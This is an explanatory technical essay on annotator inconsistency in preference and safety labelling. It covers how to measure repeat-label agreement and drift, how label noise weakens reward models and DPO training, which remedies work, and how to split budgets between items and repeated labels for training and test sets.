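Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points less harmful. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it doesn't cancel out like random noise.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here because nobody rated a prompt twice. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. Someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious prompts could have a high ratio. Suppose one annotator gives every drug-related prompt at least 90, while another gives the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 90. The second has a lower average and more varied scores within the theme, even if both would repeat every score exactly. The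 link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore partly reflect the threshold people set for a high score.

The paper reports that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, the researchers simulate majority votes among five randomly drawn annotators, using 50 on the 100-point scale as the cut-off between harmless and harmful. Seventeen verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the figure is based on their sum, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of the verdicts. Removing a random half would also flip some close verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

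Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistencies are not simply due to inattention, which clearer tasks and better screening would mostly solve. They say the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and vary with the wording and type of content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain.

The reply makes it unlikely that a few careless people caused the whole problem, but it doesn't rule out inattention. Someone can pass a check and still click through a greeting a few minutes later. Small talk also gives people little reason to concentrate, so inattention could depend on the type of content. A designer can test for inattention by repeating some replies whose labels are obvious. If annotators repeat 98% of their answers to these but only 70% of their answers to borderline replies, carelessness probably isn't the main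 problem.

### Random changes and changes with a direction

Some annotators change their answers at random, while others gradually become stricter or more lenient. The designer can tell these apart by counting the changes in each direction. Suppose 20 of 100 repeated safety labels change. If ten go from safe to unsafe and ten go the other way, the changes look random. If 18 go from safe to unsafe and two go the other way, the annotator has almost certainly become stricter. On a numerical scale, the average change shows whether ratings have moved up or down, while the average absolute change also includes random variation.

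Annotators can change many of their labels even when the total number stays about the same, as *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) shows. Twenty-five people, ten of them psychologists or communication experts, looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. The total number of technique labels hardly changed (1,821 and then 1,816), but on average annotators kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. The "liking" label became 25% less common and the "labeling" label 46% more common, partly because people replaced one with the other. Markiewicz and colleagues think annotators were moving from broad impressions to more specific categories.

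The annotators seem to have learned something, since they worked faster and reported more confidence, and the experts described more intentions and consequences in their written answers. Experts also repeated their technique labels more consistently than the others (average alpha of 0.51 against 0.39). However, agreement between annotators rose only slightly, from 0.319 to 0.327.

The researchers also tested the labels by giving them to a language model as examples. The model matched the annotators' labels on the other dialogues slightly better when given the later labels than the earlier ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the later labels are of higher quality. But the annotators attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, and both the later labels and the test labels came after that session. They may match because they reflect the same interpretation,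 whether or not it is more accurate.

Relabelling can also appear to improve agreement because of how researchers choose the items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators rescored 250 texts on a scale from objective (0) to subjective (100). The researchers had picked 220 of these because their first-round scores were extremely far apart. The two annotators' scores for the 250 texts barely correlated in the first round but had a correlation of 0.68 in the second. That was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42).

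This could mean that both people had learned to apply the same standard. But agreement would rise even without any learning, because some of the original disagreements must have come from unusually high or low scores that people wouldn't normally repeat. This effect is called regression to the mean. The two people's original scores for all 1,000 texts had a correlation of 0.63, so the second round mostly brought agreement on the disputed texts back to its usual level. To measure learning or consistency, a designer should repeat randomly chosen items, not disputed ones.

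### Does agreement fall when people label further apart?

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* uses sentiment labels that three native speakers gave to 3,555 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Its kappa measures agreement between the three speakers, not each speaker's consistency with themselves.

| Time between the first and last person's label | Tweets | Kappa |
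|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The paper concludes that labelling at the same time is the strongest predictor of agreement and recommends shorter labelling periods. But the time between labels grew as the project went on, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last. Kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 between those batches, while the runs of identical labels described earlier grew longer and university deadlines approached. Tiredness or lack of time could therefore have both lowered agreement and spread the work over more days.

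If the passage of time caused the disagreement, kappa should fall gradually, but it drops from 0.98 to 0.80 after the first minute and then stays there for up to a day. The annotators typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so all three must have kept almost exactly in step to label 901 tweets within a minute of each other. They may have been working in the same room and discussing difficult tweets. According to the paper, they worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but that wouldn't have stopped them from talking. Even without talking, people who work side by side may share a temporary interpretation that none of them would apply a week later.

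A fairer test would compare short and long gaps within the same batch, or assign the gaps at random. The annotators could also relabel a random sample of early and late tweets. If each annotator stayed self-consistent while agreement between annotators fell, they probably developed different standards. If both self-consistency and agreement fell, tiredness or carelessness is more likely.

### A monitoring plan

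Suppose ten annotators will each label 1,000 medicines replies over six weeks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Here, 60 repeats each would add 6% to the work:

| Gap | Repeats per annotator | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Same day, at least 20 replies later | 20 | To find slips and answers that were never firm |
| Two weeks | 20 | To measure consistency once people have forgotten their answers |
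| One month | 20 | To find slow changes in standards |

If people give the same answer about 75% of the time, 20 repeats measure one person's consistency only to within about 19 percentage points, which is enough to find someone who is guessing but little else. Using all 60 of that person's repeats narrows this to about 11 points. The ten annotators' 200 repeats for each time gap measure the group's consistency to within about six points. Repeating a fixed percentage of replies doesn't work for people who label few of them, since 5% of 200 replies is only ten.

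The designer can then run the checks as follows:

1. Choose the replies to repeat at random before labelling starts, and use different ones for each gap. Add a few with obvious labels to test for inattention.
2. Ask a pharmacist to label all of these replies, without telling the annotators which ones they are.
3. For each safety sub-question and each gap, record the number of repeats, the share with the same answer, kappa, and the number of changes in each direction.
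4. Analyse repeats separately if the instructions changed between the two answers.

Suppose a quarter of the 200 answers for one gap change, which is 50 answers. If the changes were random, 33 or more would rarely go in the same direction, so a split that uneven is worth investigating.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in both directions, mostly on borderline replies | An unclear rule or a hard judgement | Clarify the rule, or collect more labels for such replies |
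| Changes on obvious replies too | Inattention or a confusing screen | Check the layout and shorten the sessions |
| One person becomes stricter or more lenient | A change in that person's standard | Go through the borderline examples with them again |
| Everyone moves towards the pharmacist's labels | Learning | Relabel the earliest replies |
| Everyone moves away from the pharmacist's labels | A shared misreading or falling standards | Pause, retrain and relabel the later replies |

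For descriptive labels, such as whether a reply is too blunt, the pharmacist's view doesn't matter and a changed opinion isn't necessarily an error. The designer should keep both answers with their dates and ask a few annotators why they changed their minds before excluding anyone.

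## What inconsistent labels do to the systems trained on them

Suppose monitoring shows that annotators who compare the same two replies about medicines a second time make the same choice 68% of the time. To judge whether that is good enough, the designer needs to know how many labels are likely to be wrong and how much the wrong labels harm training.

### From a repeat rate to an error rate

In the simplest model, every comparison has one right answer, and each judgement is right with the same probability p, independently of all the others. Two judgements match if both are right or both are wrong, so

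agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If annotators do better than chance, this gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 68% therefore implies p = 0.80, or one wrong label in five. Even a perfect model would match a single label only 80% of the time. A majority of three labels would be right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences correctly. By the same formula, the 74% repeat rate for such preferences implies a ceiling of about 85%, so inconsistent labels would account for about 15 of the model's 27 percentage points of error. But with only 46 repeats, the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

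Each assumption can fail. Suppose 36% of comparisons are obvious and the other 64% are so close that annotators choose at random. Agreement is again 68%, but now only 68% of labels are right, and a majority vote of three annotators is no more accurate because it is still right only half the time on the close comparisons. Judgements also aren't independent if annotators remember their first answer or if the same feature misleads all of them. In both cases the formula overstates the labels' accuracy.

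A question may have no single right answer. If 80% of people prefer reply A, 20% prefer reply B and nobody makes a mistake, two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time.

### How random flips shrink a reward model's scores

A reward model turns preference rates into score differences. Suppose a share q of careful judgements would favour reply A, and each label then flips with probability e. The share of labels that favour A becomes

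q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = (1 − 2e)q + e

The score gap that fits a preference rate q is ln(q / (1 − q)), the inverse of the formula in the first section. When 20% of labels are flipped, the gaps change as follows.

| Careful judgements favouring A | Labels favouring A | Score gap without flips | Score gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
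| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With enough data, the better reply still gets the higher score at any flip rate below 50%. But the score gap shrinks most where the preference is clearest. The gap in the last row is about 11 times the gap in the first without flips, but less than six times with them. If the last row is about an overdose and the first about a clumsy sentence, a chatbot trained on the noisier scores gets a weaker signal that the overdose is far worse.

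Errors that lean in one direction are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose 80% of careful annotators would prefer a plain reply with a dose limit to a fluent one without it. If 32% of labels flip at random, 61% of labels still favour the plain reply. Suppose instead that the same number of labels change because 40% of the people who would have chosen the plain reply don't notice that the fluent one lacks the limit. Then 48% of labels favour the plain reply, so the reward model gives the fluent reply the higher score, and collecting more labels makes this result more certain.

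The crowdworkers who missed more factual errors in confident texts, in the study by Hosking and colleagues, made errors of this kind.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early test with T5-Large, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model, treated as a perfect judge, labelled pairs of summaries and chatbot replies. The researchers corrupted some of its labels, then trained T5-Large on the resulting labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference labels to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. The judge then compared the model's outputs from before and after training.

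When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%, where the labels contained no information. At a given error rate, it made little difference whether the errors were spread evenly across all pairs or fell mostly on closely matched pairs.

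In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on them. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa, and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The formula above predicts that the gap will halve at about 15% when 95% of people share a preference, and at 25% when the preference is very slight, so DeBERTa roughly matched the prediction and Gemma tolerated more flips than predicted.

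With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy, the usual measure, fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels. It also relied more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Random errors can therefore weaken the signal and may also lead the model to rely more on superficial features.

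Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The benefit over a random choice shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. Yet the models trained on flipped labels gave their choices steadily higher scores as they had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the replies were improving. The benefit was measured by a reward model trained on the original labels, which are also doubtful. When Wu asked 50 new people to compare replies from the dataset, they agreed with its labels only 56% of the time.

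Wu found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed DeBERTa's ranking on 40% of test pairs, whereas reversing the clearest 30% changed it on 23%. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding about close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while an annotator who can't tell which of two replies is better will still get about half of such pairs right. Ordinary indecision should therefore do less damage than Wu's reversals did.

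Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that small errors in the labelled strength of a preference hardly affect the accuracy of reward models. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one reply, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. In some versions they randomly moved labels one level up or down, and in others replaced labels with random ones. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

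| Share of labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving a label one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference. A random label reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing half the labels with random ones reverses about 21% of preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level changes "systematic", but labels were equally likely to move up or down, so the experiment didn't test annotators who all lean the same way.

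Some training tolerates far more errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models that learn by being rewarded for right answers. The study replaced some correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common mistake. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, most results stayed close to those with a clean key. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% wrong, but at 50%, Llama models got worse, as did Qwen models on graph problems. These problems have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to judgements of tone or safety.

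The damage a developer should expect from inconsistent labels depends on the error rate in real data. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for Anthropic's dataset. Counting every disagreement with an expert as an error can exaggerate the rate, because experts are inconsistent too. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with crowdworkers on about 37% of comparisons. The crowdworkers' error rate was therefore about 37% if the researchers were always right, but about 25% by the formula for p if both groups were equally error-prone. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a 25% error rate did modest damage, while 37% was close to the point where performance fell steeply.

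### What the remedies assume

Every remedy has to treat some answers as more trustworthy than others, and most of them can mistake an unusual opinion for an error.

| Remedy | What it assumes | When it can erase a minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling doubtful items | More answers will correct the first one | When a majority vote replaces a sincere minority answer |
| Dropping weak preferences | Weak preferences are mostly noise | When one group expresses its views more mildly |
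| Weighting annotators by reliability | Each comparison has one true preference | When people with unusual tastes get low scores |
| Noise-aware training | The developer knows how often labels flip | When the minority is no larger than the assumed flip rate |
| Predicting the spread of answers | Different answers reflect different views | Least likely to, but errors can look like a minority view |

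Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested relabelling on four language tasks, using datasets that already had several labels per item. They trained a model on 10,000 items with one label each, picked the 1,000 items whose labels fitted its predictions worst, and added two more labels to each. This raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points compared with using 12,000 items with one label each. Those gains are small beside the variation between training runs, but picking the items to relabel at random did worse on all four tasks. In the sentiment task, 57% of the labels selected by the model's predictions were wrong. Some of the others may have been reasonable minority readings.

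Annotators should not see the earlier label when they relabel. Wu asked people to explain why they had chosen a reply, but on some screens showed them the reply they had rejected. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, so asking people to confirm or justify an old answer is a poor way to find mistakes.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped weak preferences and used only 291 strong ones out of 673 in total. The rough 59% repeat rate for slight preferences implies p = 0.71. A slight preference would then contain about a third as much information as a strong one, so dropping it wastes data. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a developer can reasonably train on a weak preference, such as when someone chooses A in 75% of contexts.

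A developer can also keep weak preferences and train the model on how strong each preference is. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model to predict how strongly people preferred a reply. It made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model that treated all preferences alike.

Gao and colleagues found that removing close pairs helped when errors fell mostly on those pairs, even if over half the data was removed. It did not help when errors were spread evenly. They measured closeness with the same perfect judge that graded the results, so the benefit is likely to be smaller in a real project. Removing inconsistent annotators instead of pairs can change the labelling standard, as suggested by Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that 18.6% of verdicts flipped.

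**Weighting by reliability.** Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 using three preference-training methods, each with and without their reliability estimates. An automatic judge compared the models' replies with GPT-4's. Using the estimates raised the length-corrected win rate in all 12 comparisons, typically by two to three percentage points. On a second benchmark, which had harder requests, it raised the win rate in ten of 12.

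Most of the benefit seems to have come from deciding which pairs to use. The method treated 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and left them out, while simple pooling left out 12%. For Llama trained with DPO, the length-corrected win rate was 35.6% with ordinary labels and 37.5% with the method's winners and ties. Adding the weights raised it to 38.3%. Under these weights, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators counts a little over half as much as a unanimous one.

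HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed answers as one person's, all the second-listed answers as another's, and so on. The gains on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that the method can find reliable annotators.

**Noise-aware training.** Training works by making a number called the loss as small as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate ε:

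corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this undoes the attenuation described earlier. If 77% of labels favour reply A and ε is 0.2, the model learns a preference rate of (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.95. The formula is undefined at ε = 0.5 because it divides by zero.

The correction is risky if the assumed flip rate is too high. If only 10% of labels flip and 86% favour A, assuming 20% gives (0.86 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.10, an impossible preference rate of 110%, and training will keep widening the score gap without limit. If nobody makes a mistake and 20% of people really prefer B, the same assumption gives a corrected rate of 100% for A, which erases the minority preference.

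*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that flip rates of 5–20% cover most real datasets, which looks low beside the estimates above. A single rate also can't fit both obvious and close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested training methods on labels whose chance of being flipped depended on the item. Ordinary DPO deteriorated fastest, several noise-aware methods did moderately well, and the paper's own method, which estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, did best. But the researchers generated the flips themselves, which favours a method designed for such flips.

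Training a model to predict the share of annotators who chose each reply preserves minority views, but it also preserves mistakes. If 20% of labels flip, a reply that everyone would prefer after careful thought will look like an 80/20 split. If annotators give the same answer 98% of the time when asked again, the split mostly reflects real disagreement, but if they do so only 68% of the time, random errors could explain all of it.

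### 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times

Suppose the designer can pay for 3,000 labels, each right 80% of the time. Labelling 3,000 items once gives 2,400 right labels and 600 wrong ones. Labelling 1,000 items three times and taking the majority gives 896 right and 104 wrong. The smaller dataset has a lower error rate, but the model trains on a third as many items.

A rough way to compare them is to multiply the number of items by (2p − 1)², since random errors shrink the signal by a factor of 2p − 1:

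- 3,000 items labelled once: 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080
- 1,000 items labelled three times: 1,000 × 0.792² ≈ 627

By this measure, the single labels contain about 1.7 times as much information. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on labels in this three-to-one ratio. Models trained on 12,000 single labels scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than those trained on 4,000 majority labels in all 11 combinations of task and model.

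Single labels also did well when the aim was to predict a whole panel's answers. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in all 15 budget comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer. On one emotion dataset, the first extra label on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, and the next by only 0.22.

Three labels per item are better when new items are expensive. If a pharmacist writes each reply, the calculation above favours three labels once a reply costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. Repeated labelling can also help when labels are very noisy. A 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues found this for some decision trees, a simple kind of model. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), on marking objects in images, found that repeated labelling could help when the budget was small but didn't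 always bring much benefit.

The designer can also combine the two plans. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) proposes labelling every item once, then spending the rest on whichever item is currently most uncertain. In Chen and colleagues' sentiment task, the best split was two-thirds of the budget on first labels and one-third on relabelling. For 3,000 labels, that means labelling 2,000 items once and adding two labels to each of the 500 most uncertain.

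Some of the labelling budget should go to a pharmacist, who can catch dangers that all the crowdworkers miss. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weaker ones at 10 cents each on five tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 to about $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. The exact amounts will differ for other tasks and models.

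### Why a test set needs some repeats

Random labelling errors partly cancel out in training because the model learns from many similar items. In a test set, they lower a good model's score no matter how many items it contains. If labels are right 80% of the time, a safety classifier that is right on 95% of replies will score 77%. With majority labels from three people, it would score about 86%.

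The designer can correct this without labelling every item twice. If p is known, the true accuracy is (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.95. Two independent labels on a random 200 replies would estimate p to within about six percentage points, if the assumptions of the simple model hold. A pharmacist should also check some of the replies to catch mistakes that both annotators make.

Repeat labels are less useful when the designer only wants to know which of two classifiers is better. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. Taking the majority of three labels widens the expected gap between the classifiers by at most 50%. Labelling three times as many items instead reduces the random error, which helps as much as widening the gap by 73%. They also checked billions of combinations of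 accuracies and smaller budgets, and one label was always best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports a similar result for people rating several systems. The systems' rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

Dorner and Hardt's result does not always hold, for example when items are expensive or when labelling errors favour the worse classifier. If annotators overrate fluent replies, a classifier that also overrates them may appear more accurate than it is.

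The result also assumes that each item has one correct label. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied tests where the truth is a spread of opinions, such as how toxic people find a post. They simulated ratings based on real datasets and found that even five to ten per item were often too few to compare two models reliably. For a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could give more reproducible results.

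To compare two safety classifiers, the designer of the medicines questionnaire could therefore collect just one label for most replies, with enough repeat labels and pharmacist checks to estimate the classifiers' true accuracy. Testing whether a model can predict how many users will find a reply too blunt requires many more people to label each reply.
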